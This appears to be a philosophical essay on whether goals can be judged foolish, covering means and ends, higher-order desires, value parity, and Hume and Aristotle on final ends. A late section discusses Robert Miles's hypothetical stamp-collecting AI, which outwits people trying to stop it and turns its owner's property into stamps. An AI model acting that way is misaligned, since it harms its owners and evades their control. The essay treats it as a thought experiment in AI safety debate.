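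The example also shows that we need to say what the agent would do instead. If the bus is reliable, taking it is worth +1 for seeing the friend compared with staying at home. Compared with taking an equally reliable underground train, it is worth 0, though nobody would call it stupid. Simon noticed a related weakness in his own account. Simonsen (1994) explains in *Herbert A. Simon* that Simon thought describing decisions as chains of means and ends hides the comparison between alternatives. He recommended listing the possible strategies, working out everything that would follow from each, and comparing the results.

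Some means add nothing even though they help cause the result. In another case from the encyclopedia, a doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. She could also give him a second drug, which would neutralise the first and then combine with it to produce a third that relieves the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the patient would get relief without it, so its worth is 0. There would be no point in giving it however cheap it became, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it at all, rather than a reason that the cost outweighs.

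### Means that work and are still bad to aim at

The flight to Alaska from the first section, which costs more than the job there will pay, is a mild case. Flying scores +1 for reaching Alaska compared with staying at home, but it is still a mistake when the traveller could sail for free. So we can't accept the principle that someone who ought to reach an end ought to take any means sufficient for it. We can still say that she has some reason to fly, and that the cost outweighs it.

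Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, has been invited to review a book, and he ought to review it. He must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. His colleague Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and would almost certainly write it. Suppose we measure the worth of accepting by the chance that it leads to a review, and this is 0.05 for Procrastinate and 0.95 for Dispatch. Procrastinate then seems to have less reason to accept, even though accepting is just as necessary for him.

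Accepting may even be harmful. Suppose that if Procrastinate declines, the editor will ask someone else, who has a 0.8 chance of delivering the review. If he accepts, the editor will ask nobody else. If the higher goal is for the book to be reviewed by anyone at all, accepting is worth 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75.

Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter points out that Procrastinate can't do both, so we would have to give up the attractive principle that if a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it must be possible for him to do both. One could keep the principle by saying that he ought to accept after all, and then write the review.

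I suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how we treat his laziness.

A colleague who is deciding whom to ask will treat it as a fact about him and use the figure of 0.05. But whether Procrastinate writes the review is up to him, so it would be strange for him to turn down the work on the grounds that he is going to decide not to do it. The worth formula matches the colleague's point of view, since it includes the agent's later choices among the things to predict.

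In the encyclopedia's most extreme case, someone has a reason to improve college policy, but changes need unanimous approval and one old don, a senior member of the college, resists every change. The reformer can succeed only by killing him. If everyone else supports the change, killing the don scores +1 as a means of improving the policy, which is the highest score a means can have.

Some philosophers deny that the reformer has any reason to kill the don, which would mean that reasons do not always pass down even to necessary means. Others think he does have a reason, and that saying so only sounds wrong because the reasons against murder are so much stronger. Raz takes this position on a similar example from John Broome, in which a person could avoid feeling hungry this afternoon by eating lunch or by killing himself. Broome thinks the person plainly has no reason to kill himself. Raz replies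 that strong reasons against an action do not normally show that there are no reasons for it. He adds, following Mark Schroeder, that when we say there is a reason to do something, people assume we mean a fairly weighty one.

Changing the don's case slightly gives Raz some support. Suppose that only members who are present can vote, and the reformer could send the don on a pleasant holiday that week. The reformer would have a reason to buy the ticket, because it would keep the don from voting. Killing him would also keep him from voting, which suggests that the reformer has the same reason to do that. An opponent can still answer that the wrongness of murder cancels this reason instead of outweighing it, though on either view the reformer should not kill the don.

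The case also shows that a bad means can count against the goal it serves. If improving the policy requires a murder, that is a strong reason to leave the policy as it is. Reform might have been a sensible goal until the reformer learned that it required a murder.

Wood can explain cases like these by pointing to other goals. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, Edward Banfield mentions a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats in the cellar. The man achieved the end he was actively seeking but ignored what Banfield calls a contextual end, something he wasn't trying to bring about but couldn't sacrifice without loss. Burning the house down was foolish relative to his goal of having somewhere to live, which was presumably why he wanted the rats gone.

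The don's survival is not above the reform in the way that riding is above bridle-making, because the reformer did not set out to improve college policy in order to keep the don alive. If his survival supersedes the reform, it must do so in some other sense. Killing the don is worth +1 for improving the policy and about −1 for keeping him alive, and we cannot tell from these figures which goal should override the other.

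## What puts one goal above another?

As the don's case suggests, one goal can override another without being what the other is for. Wood's word "supersedes" could refer to either relation, or to at least two others. An addict may put staying clean above his next dose in the sense that he wishes the desire to stay clean would win. Someone may also judge one goal better than another in some respect, as the judge of a piano competition ranks one player above another for musical talent. These four relations work differently and can put the same goals in different orders, but they are easy to mistake for a single ranking because they often go together.

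### Setting the target for a lower goal

Simon's walker goes to the mailbox for the sake of posting a letter. It is less clear what "for the sake of" could mean in a machine, but control theory offers a mechanism. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe living things as systems that act to keep what they perceive close to a target, much as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Each control loop compares a perceptual signal, p, with a reference signal, r, which is its target. The difference between the two drives the loop's output, the output changes the surroundings, and the change shows up in p. Once the loop has settled,

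p = r × G/(1 + G) + d/(1 + G)

Here d is the perceptual signal that an outside disturbance would produce without feedback. G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself after going once around the loop. The larger G is, the closer p comes to the target.

Suppose the ball-catching machine has an accurate compass and a loop with a gain of 99 that controls its heading. If the target heading is 30 degrees, the machine settles at 29.7 degrees. A slope in the floor that would turn an uncontrolled machine by 10 degrees turns this one by only 0.1 degrees.

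A second loop can be added above the first. It responds to the direction from the machine to the ball, which must stay constant for the machine to intercept the ball, and it sets the target heading for the loop below. When the ball slows down on grass, that direction begins to drift, so the upper loop changes the target heading and the lower loop turns the wheels until the heading matches. The upper loop never operates the wheels. If a wheel slips, the lower loop corrects the heading before the slip has much effect on the upper loop.

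Powers and his colleagues say that spinal reflexes revealed the need for such a hierarchy. The knee-jerk reflex automatically resists disturbances, so it ought to oppose any leg movement that the brain starts. The brain can solve this by changing the reflex's target, so that the reflex produces the movement instead of resisting it. This is simpler than switching the reflex off and then on again.

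Everyday chains of goals, like the one that takes Simon's walker to the mailbox, may have the same structure. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a hierarchy of nine levels for such behaviour. In *Goals and Behavior* (2012), they treat "reference value" and "goal" as interchangeable for most purposes. Three levels are enough for exercise, according to *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age*. The long-term goal of better health sets the short-term goal of walking 10,000 steps a day, which sets the goal of taking a particular walk.

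In a control hierarchy, one goal is above another when it sets the other and not the other way round. This suggests a general test for whether one goal serves another. The lower goal should disappear when the higher one does, but the higher one should survive the loss of the lower. If the woman running for the bus hears that her office is closed, she stops wanting to catch the bus. If she hears instead that the bus is cancelled, she still wants to get to work and looks for a taxi.

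It is uncertain how far up a human mind this mechanism goes. Powers and his colleagues describe a one-minute run in which a person used a mouse to follow a moving target on a screen. The person's error was 10% of the target's range of movement, and a model with a single control loop matched the person's movements to within 3.6%, so it must have reproduced some of the mistakes. This is good evidence about following a target with a mouse, but it is not evidence that a person's principles set her plans in the same way. Powers and his colleagues call their top levels tentative, including those for principles and for concepts such as society and the self.

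The goal guiding a person's actions at a given moment may not be their highest one. Watkins (2011), in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, reviews theories on which the level in control is the one the person is attending to. Someone locking her door may think of it as keeping the house secure or merely as turning a key, and people often carry out a routine with little thought of its purpose. A clerk who insists on a form that no longer serves any purpose may be following a routine in this way.

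Two goals can also conflict even when they serve the same higher goal. Watkins's example is a person who wants to be considerate, and so tries always to tell the truth and never to upset anyone. These rules conflict when a friend who sings badly asks what she thinks of his singing. Because both rules serve the goal of being considerate, she can think about what that goal requires. She may then find something to say that is both true and kind, or decide that one rule matters more here. The college reformer can't resolve the conflict this way, because reforming the policy and sparing the don serve no common purpose that could be used to choose between them.

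A goal is not better just because it is higher in this sense. A burglar wants to learn a safe's combination because he wants to empty the safe, so emptying it is the higher goal.

### Which goal gives way

An agent that can't fully achieve two goals at once needs some rule for choosing between them. For example, a goalkeeper facing a low shot near the post in the last minute of a match wants both to win and to stay uninjured. If she dives, her chance of winning is 0.9 and her chance of staying uninjured is 0.999. If she stands still, she is certain to stay uninjured, but her chance of winning is only 0.1.

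She might give safety lexical priority, which means that winning counts only when her options tie on safety. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Standing still is safer by 0.001, so she should stand still, however much diving would help her team.

Or she might give each goal a weight and add up the results. If safety has a weight of 0.9 and winning a weight of 0.1, the scores are

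diving: 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9891

standing still: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

So she should dive, even though safety weighs nine times as much as winning. Standing still would raise her safety by 0.001 but lower her chance of winning by 0.8, which is worth it only if safety weighs more than 800 times as much as winning.

Lexical priority is stricter than a very large weight. If safety weighed a million times as much as winning, the goalkeeper should still dive whenever the risk of injury was below 0.8 in a million, but under lexical priority no risk would be small enough. Real options rarely tie exactly on safety, so the lower goal would almost never affect the choice. A college that ranked the lives of its dons lexically above everything else could not repaint the dining hall, because a falling ladder might kill one of them. John Rawls, who gave basic liberties this kind of priority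 in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that a lexical order could not in general be strictly correct, although it might be a useful approximation in special conditions.

Softening the rule by treating options as tied when they differ in safety by less than 0.01 can make preferences circular. Suppose the goalkeeper has three options, with safety of 1, 0.994 and 0.988 and chances of winning of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. She will prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, because each pair ties on safety and the later option is more likely to win. But she will also prefer the first to the third, because they differ in safety by 0.012. A fixed standard works better. She could rule out any option with a safety below 0.99 and then choose the one with the best chance of winning. I think most people who say "safety first" mean something like this, and by this standard the goalkeeper should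 dive.

To apply the relative-judgement reply, we need to know not only that a lower goal harms a higher one, but also how much harm it does and how much the higher goal matters compared with the lower one. Suppose the goalkeeper's safety ranks above winning, and diving is bad for her safety. Diving is then foolish relative to safety if safety has lexical priority, but not if safety has a weight of 0.9 and winning 0.1, because the danger is far too small.

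Giving the don's life more weight than college policy is enough to protect him, without any special rule. If killing him would score +1 for the reform and −1 for his survival, the weighted total would then be negative.

We could try to infer the weights from what people do, but they might disagree with the result. If the goalkeeper dives, safety presumably weighs at most 800 times as much as winning for her. By the same reasoning, the drug outweighs health for an addict who takes it every day, but he might tell us that his health matters more to him.

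### Wanting a different desire to win

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict of this kind in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. If a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts may want to desire the drug so that he knows what the craving is like, without ever wanting that desire to make him take it.

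Frankfurt compares two addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls an agent like this a wanton, and he counts all young children and non-human animals with desires as wantons. A wanton addict can reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who is after it. Wood's machine, if it has desires at all, would be a wanton too.

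For the unwilling addict, staying clean is clearly a higher goal than taking the drug, because he sides with his desire to stay clean. It ranks higher even though he doesn't take the drug in order to stay clean, and even though his desire to stay clean doesn't prevail when the two desires conflict.

Other philosophers and economists took up similar ideas in the same decade. Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) fitted preferences about preferences into decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A person may prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference. These two preferences do not contradict each other, because the first compares two actions and the second compares two states of her own mind.

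Amartya Sen, in "Rational Fools" (1977), proposed that people can rank whole rankings. Someone choosing among meat, fish and vegetables can order them in six ways, without ties. Suppose that by taste she puts meat first, then fish, then vegetables, but thinks the reverse order would be morally best. From that alone, we could not say what she thinks of the other four orders. Sen's ranking of rankings includes them, so she can regard a taste for fish over meat as an improvement even if she never comes to prefer vegetables. It can therefore describe a person who knows she will not live up to her ideal but still cares how far she falls short.

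Higher-order preferences seem to be just what Wood needs, because they provide a standard of the agent's own by which its goal can be bad.

Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), asked why a desire should have any authority merely because it is about another desire. A second-order volition is itself a desire. If an addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, adding a desire that the second should win gives him a third desire, which he may not care about. He would then be a wanton with respect to his second-order desires. A third-order desire to approve the second-order one would raise the same question, as would a desire of any higher order.

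Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971. He wrote that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with one of her first-order desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this was either an arbitrary refusal to go any higher or an admission that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, puts one desire above another. If commitment does this, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action without forming any desires about her desires.

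Watson thinks that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. He therefore separates what a person values from what she desires. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, but she sees no reason to do it, not even one that other reasons outweigh. For Watson, her values are the principles and ends that she would, when calm and not deceiving herself, put forward as those of a good and defensible life. She can reject some of her values on the basis of others, but if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge.

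Charles Taylor adds that people don't always rank desires by how much they want things. Someone who is hungry may fit her desires together by putting off eating so that she can have both a swim and a meal. But someone who is tempted to do something cowardly may refuse because it is base, even if it wouldn't get in the way of anything else she wants.

In later essays Frankfurt tried to explain how the series of higher desires could end without ending arbitrarily. "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) compares ending the series to checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but once she is confident that any further check would give the same answer, she has a good reason to stop. In the same way, someone who isn't conflicted about which desire should move her doesn't need to consult a higher one. "The Faintest Passion" (1992) adds that she only needs to be satisfied with her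 desire, in the sense that she has no inclination to change it, and doesn't need a further attitude of approval.

This stops the regress but gives up much of the original idea. A person's second-order desire now has authority because she is at peace with it, and she could equally be at peace with a first-order desire. So the order of a desire no longer explains its authority. Being at peace with a desire is also a doubtful basis for authority, because a person can stop resisting it when she is worn out or depressed.

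In the anthology's introduction, Watson notes that the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* may well have desires that conform to their second-order volitions, because other people arranged their minds that way. He says this worry about where such attitudes come from applies equally to his own essay. Even in her calmest moments, a conditioned citizen could sincerely describe her conditioning as the good life.

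### Better in what respect?

In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on incomparable values, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in terms of some value, which she calls the covering value of the comparison. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. If someone says that philosophy is better than pushpin, a children's game, we can't fully understand the claim until we know whether they mean that philosophy gives more understanding or that it is more relaxing.

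Chang argues that "better" works like "greater". One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it can't just be greater. Likewise, one thing can be better than another only with respect to some value, which Chang calls the covering value. A covering value can be as broad as moral goodness or as narrow as pleasing one's grandmother. It may also have several parts, as philosophical talent includes originality and clarity of thought. It doesn't need a unit of measurement, because we can often rank things without saying how far apart they are.

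The covering value also determines which reasons are relevant to a choice. Chang imagines a judge who awards first prize in a piano competition to Anastice rather than Beatrice. When Beatrice demands to know why, the judge can't justify the choice by saying that Anastice looked more attractive or played the judge's favourite Chopin, because the prize is for musical talent. Nor is it enough to say that Anastice's phrasing was delightful if Beatrice's was more so.

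Not everyone specifies a covering value when comparing things, but doing so often helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that two careers may be incomparable in the sense of purpose they would give a person, while one is clearly better for financial stability. If Chang is right, someone who says that safety is a higher goal than winning still has to say in what respect it is higher. The weights the goalkeeper gives to safety and winning must come from some view of what matters in the match, or in her life, that includes both.

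A covering value may still leave neither goal above the other. Philosophers have usually assumed that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and after much thought neither seems better for her overall. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the accounting firm offers her another £1,000 a year, accounting still doesn't seem better than skydiving, so the two were not equal.

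This is the small-improvement argument, and by itself it leaves open the possibility that the careers can't be compared at all. According to Boot (2008), Joseph Raz takes that view of such cases and thinks that reason can't guide the choice. Chang replies with the chaining argument. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was certainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang imagines a series of sculptors running from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. A difference that small surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, and if neither was more creative and they were not equal, they must have been on a par.

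Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this looks like the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step we can apparently prove that a single grain is a heap. The argument fails because "heap" is vague. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague too, a long series of harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion in the same way.

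The main rival to Chang's view is John Broome's, that the hard cases are cases of vagueness. If accounting paid very little, skydiving would be the better career for this woman, and if it paid very well, accounting would be. In between, there may be a range of salaries at which it is neither true nor false that accounting is better. An extra £1,000 can easily leave the salary within that range, which explains the small-improvement argument without a fourth relation.

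Chang answers that vague cases feel different. If somebody is borderline bald, we can settle the matter by stipulation. But if the woman picks a career by tossing a coin, she may reasonably feel that she has left something unresolved. This seems right, but it doesn't show that there is a fourth relation. Much more depends on a career than on whether a man counts as bald, so a borderline case of "better for my life" might well trouble us more even if it is vague in exactly the same way.

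On either view, there can be two goals neither of which supersedes the other, even if the agent knows all the facts and is clear about what she is comparing the goals for. A critic would then be mistaken to call one goal foolish on the grounds that the other supersedes it.

A value in Chang's sense need not be anyone's goal, so even if every comparison is relative to a value, it doesn't follow that every judgement of a goal is relative to a further goal, as Wood claimed. The judge can rank Anastice above Beatrice in musical talent even if nobody in the room cares about music. Similarly, one rod is longer than another only in respect of length, but its length doesn't depend on what anybody wants. A critic can therefore agree with Chang and still insist that nuclear war is a bad thing to aim at in respect of human welfare, whatever the madman's goals are. The madman may ask why he should care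 about human welfare, but that is a different question from whether the judgement is true.

### The ranking that Wood's reply needs

Service is enough for judging an instrumental goal, as with the tennis player at the net. But it doesn't give Wood a way to judge final goals, because a cellist who plays for its own sake isn't serving a higher goal. Higher-order preference is too narrow, because a dog that chases a ball into traffic acts foolishly relative to staying alive, even though dogs presumably have no views about which of their desires they should act on. If the reply relies on covering values, it is no longer the view that goals are judged relative to other goals.

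The remaining possibility is that one goal ranks above another if it takes priority when the two conflict. The cellist's goal is then foolish if playing interferes with a higher-ranked goal, such as keeping her job, and the harm to that goal outweighs the value of playing. This explains most everyday complaints about people's final goals, but only by assuming the ranking, and it doesn't apply to a final goal that interferes with nothing else.

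It also means we can't find the superseding goal just by asking what the lower goal is for. A pilot flying passengers to Lisbon keeps the aircraft safe in order to get them there, so reaching Lisbon is the higher goal in the sense of service. Safety isn't the purpose of the flight, since the aircraft would have been safer on the ground.

Halfway to Lisbon, an engine warning comes on. If she continues, she has a 0.98 chance of arriving that evening and a 0.02 chance of crashing. If she turns back, she will certainly land safely but will not reach Lisbon. Continuing is worth +0.98 relative to reaching Lisbon, so it is sensible relative to that goal. Flying safely serves that goal too, but safety has priority when the two conflict, and a 2% chance of killing everyone on board is far too great a risk to take to arrive on time. Continuing is therefore foolish relative to safety.

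Safety has priority because it serves a more important goal, the survival of the passengers, but they aren't flying to Lisbon in order to survive. If we ask what the trip is for, and then what that is for, we will probably come to a holiday or a business meeting, and we may never reach the goal that made the pilot turn round.

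## Where does the chain of higher goals end?

Anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for will eventually run out of answers. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man does it "because he desires to keep his health", and he wants health "because sickness is painful". If we then ask for a reason why he hates pain, Hume writes, "it is impossible he can ever give any". Hume calls avoiding pain an ultimate end.

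The man could also say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He writes that "it is impossible there can be a progress in infinitum" and that "something must be desirable on its own account".

Hume claims that every chain of goals must stop somewhere. He also claims that ultimate ends appeal entirely to our feelings, "without any dependance on the intellectual faculties", but this does not follow from the first claim. A man who avoids pain for its own sake can't defend doing so as a means to something else, but he might still defend it, for example by describing what a bad toothache is like.

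Hume also supports the second claim by arguing that reason can discover only facts and relations, and that someone can know all of these and still want something terrible. When Oedipus killed Laius, he did not know that Laius was his father, so he was mistaken about the facts, like the woman who poured petrol into her tonic. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her, so Hume concludes that his fault lay in his feelings. Hume would presumably have said the same of the madman with the nuclear button. This argument is persuasive if reason is limited in the way Hume believed, but someone who thinks that we can also reason about what is worth wanting will reject that premise.

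*Hume's Infinite Regress Arguments* (2016), a blog post, points out that Hume's earlier book, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, contains a similar argument about beliefs. A person may infer one event from another, and that one from a third, but eventually she must reach something she sees or remembers. Hume thought this left no room for doubt. Yet people do correct what they see. A stick standing in water looks bent, but someone who runs her hand along it will find that it is straight. She didn't infer the bent look from anything else, but she can still discover it was misleading. So even if a final goal doesn't rest on any other goal, the agent might find fault with it by comparing it with other things she wants.

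### Whether all chains end in one place

One of the man's two chains ends in avoiding pain and the other in pleasure, and Hume adds that virtue is also desirable on its own account. The number of ultimate ends matters for Wood's reply because if everything a person wanted led up to a single end, she could judge all her other goals by it, and only that end would go unjudged.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems to argue that the chain does end. He supposes that we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, because then the process would go on to infinity and "our desire would be empty and vain" (trans. W. D. Ross). The end we desire for its own sake, he says, must be the chief good.

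Many philosophers think Aristotle commits a fallacy here. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, lists J. L. Ackrill, Peter Geach and Elizabeth Anscombe among them. On their reading, he starts from the fact that every chain of goals ends somewhere and infers that all chains end in the same place. Reeve, a translator of the *Ethics*, explains a similar step in the book's opening lines by noting that even if each boy loves a girl, there need not be one girl whom all the boys love.

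The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some". If we write Pxy for "x is pursued because of y", and count a final end as pursued because of itself, they are

for every end x, there is some final end y such that Pxy

there is some final end y such that, for every end x, Pxy

The woman who runs for the bus and plays the cello in the evening shows that every chain can end without all chains ending in the same goal. If she wants her job for its own sake, both of her chains end, but in different goals. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), criticises Aristotle's proof but keeps part of the idea. She argues that if there is intentional action at all, some chains of reasons for acting must occur.

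Vranas defends Aristotle by taking his sentence literally, as Michael Wedin had done in 1981. On this reading, Aristotle states two conditions and says what follows if both are true, rather than inferring the single end from the fact that chains stop. The first condition is that there is a universal end, for the sake of which we pursue every end. The second is that there is a non-instrumental end, which we don't pursue for the sake of any other.

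Vranas proves that if both conditions hold, exactly one end is universal, and it is also the only non-instrumental one. Let a be a universal end. We pursue every other end because of a, so all the others are instrumental. Since some end is non-instrumental, it must be a. If a different end b were also universal, we would pursue a because of b, which would make a instrumental and contradict the previous step.

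Without the second condition, there could be several universal ends, each pursued because of the others, and it would make little sense to call one of them the best.

This seems a fair reading, but it clears Aristotle of the fallacy by treating the universal end as a supposition. He gives that supposition some support by arguing that the other arts serve politics, as bridle-making serves riding, and that the end of politics includes theirs. A city might arrange its arts this way, but a woman who plays the cello in the evening is not obviously doing it for the city. Aristotle also allows later that there may be more than one final end, in which case we should look for the most final of them.

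Aristotle ranks goals by asking whether we ever want them for the sake of anything else. We would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, but we also choose them for the sake of happiness, and we never choose happiness for their sake. Vranas mentions someone who plays the cello both for its own sake and to contribute to a string quartet. So a person can want a goal for its own sake and still have another goal above it. If Aristotle is right about happiness, a cellist who plays for the sake of playing would have a reason to stop once she discovered that it was making her miserable.

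### Endless chains, circles and stopping places

A chain of goals could go on forever, return to an earlier goal, stop at a goal that can't be judged, or stop at one that is good in itself.

An endless chain would fit Wood's view in one respect, because every goal would have another above it. To see why Aristotle might call such desire empty, suppose that each goal is worth 0.9 for the next one and affects later goals only through it. The first goal is then worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the goal ten steps up, and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, for the goal fifty steps up, so what the agent does now makes almost no difference to anything far enough along the chain. If every link were certain, the worth would stay at 1, but the agent would still want each thing only to get the next.

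Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, says that Aristotle's remark about empty desire appears to be false, but finds it plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. It might be false of an immortal explorer who crosses each mountain range to reach the next and never runs out of mountains. Her desires don't seem empty, though probably because we imagine that she enjoys the climbing, and then she wants at least some of it for its own sake. (John Dewey, who denied that people have fixed final ends, did not mean that they have infinitely many goals at once.)

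A circle of goals is more realistic than an infinite chain. A kingdom may conquer land to feed its army and keep an army to conquer land. Vranas points out that Aristotle overlooks this possibility, which is a subtler mistake than the one his critics complain of. Even if no chain of goals is infinite, there may be no last goal, because the goals might form a circle.

Each of the kingdom's goals is sensible relative to the other, yet the whole enterprise may be pointless. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object to circles on these grounds. In a circle, a person could get everything she desires, but since she wants none of it for its own sake, she gets nothing she really wants. Vranas replies that she might also want some member of the circle for itself. For example, someone may exercise to sleep well, sleep well to be cheerful, and find it easier to exercise when she is cheerful. If she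 also likes being cheerful, her desires are not empty. But being cheerful is then a final goal, and we can ask the same questions about it as we would without the circle.

The word "supersedes" is also hard to apply to a circle of goals. If each goal serves the others, service doesn't rank any of them above the rest, and a critic can't say which should give way.

A person who has reached a final goal will probably say "I just want it", whether the goal is good in itself or merely the last thing she happens to want. If some things are good in themselves, others may not be, and she may have mistakenly stopped at one of those. If her goal is only the last thing she wants, she can't be mistaken about it unless it conflicts with something else she cares about. We can't use Hume's regress argument to decide between these views, because the chain stops on both.

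### Can a terminal goal be stupid?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that a goal can't be criticized if there is no higher goal to judge it by. He had described an imaginary machine whose only goal is to collect stamps. It predicts what would happen if it sent various data over the internet, then chooses whatever would produce the most stamps. Some viewers thought the machine was stupid because it pursued only stamps. Miles replied with an argument for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

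He begins with actions, which we can't call stupid until we know the goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid if you hope to sunbathe, but it may be sensible if you have just come out of a sauna and want to cool down. He says the same about instrumental goals. Finding a pogo stick is a stupid goal if you want to get to a distant town, but it might not be if you want to have fun. Final goals, which he calls "terminal goals", serve no further goal that we could judge them against, so he concludes that they "can't be stupid".

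Miles also explains that the machine's goal seems stupid to us because collecting stamps would be a stupid way to get what people ultimately want, and we forget that the machine doesn't want those things. Our own goals would look just as stupid to the machine, because they result in so few stamps.

This takes Wood's reply to its limit, and Miles is surely right about the pogo stick. But the conclusion about terminal goals depends on assuming that a goal can be stupid only relative to a higher goal of the same agent. The pogo stick example shows that the agent's higher goals provide one standard, without ruling out others.

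Miles judges beliefs by a different standard. If someone looks out of the window at a snowman and concludes that it is a warm day, he calls her belief stupid because it goes against the evidence in front of her, and it would be stupid whatever her goals were. But he doesn't explain why final goals can't be judged by a standard of this kind.

Miles would probably appeal to the distinction between "is" and "ought", which he discusses earlier in the same video. The fact that it is snowing doesn't imply that you ought to put on a coat unless we add something like "you ought to stay alive". He is right that a conclusion about what someone ought to do needs a premise about what someone ought to do. But that premise doesn't have to be one of the agent's goals. "Nobody ought to start a nuclear war" would work just as well, if it is true.

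Moreover, "this machine aims to collect stamps" only describes how things are. To conclude that the machine ought to send one message rather than another, we must add that agents ought to take suitable means to their goals. The machine's only goal is to collect stamps, so this principle is not one of its goals. Someone who thinks the machine would be making a mistake if it sent a message less suited to collecting stamps therefore already accepts a standard that does not come from the machine's goals.

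Miles could avoid this by saying that "stupid" only means ineffective at reaching the agent's goals. He does say that he uses "intelligence" as a technical term and that others may define it differently. He would then be right that terminal goals can't be stupid, but only because of how he defines "stupid". His practical warning still holds, because a machine that outwits everyone who tries to stop it is dangerous whatever we call its goal. But he has not answered a critic who meant that stamps are not worth such devotion.

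If there is nothing to judge a final goal by, the goal is neither stupid nor intelligent, just as a word in a language without spelling rules is neither misspelt nor spelt correctly. So the argument gives the machine's admirers no grounds for calling its goal reasonable, or as good as feeding the hungry, since comparing the two goals would also require a standard. Miles can accept this, because he attributes the machine's intelligence to its ability to understand the world, not to its goals.

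The stamp machine is also unusual in having only one final goal. A woman might want both a complete stamp collection and a close relationship with her brother, each for its own sake. He owns the last stamp she needs, and she could get it only by cheating him. If her brother matters more to her, completing the collection is foolish by her own standards, although she doesn't collect stamps for his sake. Similarly, Hume's man can't say why he hates pain, but he may realise that he avoids it too much if his fear of a routine operation is keeping him from the work he loves.

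Miles could reply that all of a person's final goals, together with the priorities among them, make up one large terminal goal. The collection could then be stupid relative to that whole, though the whole itself couldn't be stupid. This saves his principle by applying it to the whole instead of to each final goal. But when people call someone's goal stupid, they usually mean just one of the many things she wants.

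### Whose higher goal counts

As the madman's case showed, Wood's superseding goal could be the agent's own or someone else's, and Miles uses both. He judges the machine's goal by the goals of the people watching when he says it would be stupid relative to human goals, but when he says there is nothing to judge it against, he means nothing among the machine's own goals.

If goals are judged by the judge's own goals, any goal can be stupid, even the best ones. Feeding the hungry, for example, is stupid relative to the goal of collecting stamps. These verdicts may all be true, but the agent can accept them without changing her goal. If only the agent's goals count, a verdict gives her a reason to change, but a goal can't be judged unless it conflicts with another of her goals.

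In ordinary conversation the choice seldom matters. Miles observes that people don't say whose goals they mean because they tend to want similar things. Someone who tells a friend it is stupid to drive home drunk doesn't need to add "relative to staying alive", because both want that. The shorthand fails when the agent doesn't share our goals, as with a stamp machine or the madman with the button.

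With a machine there may also be a third party. Suppose a shopkeeper buys a stamp-collecting machine to get a few hundred stamps to sell, and it starts to turn everything he owns into stamps. Its goal was a bad one for him to give it, but the machine is no more at fault than the company's ball-catching robot was.

A judge might also speak for more people than herself. Hume noticed that people could hardly talk to each other if everyone praised and blamed only from their own point of view, and he thought that conversation therefore leads them to form "some general unalterable standard" of character and manners. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper (1988) explains how people could do this by setting aside what distinguishes them from others, seeing how things look from other people's positions, and arriving at a view of the interests they share. A community can then condemn Nero or the madman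 without relying on any one person's tastes.

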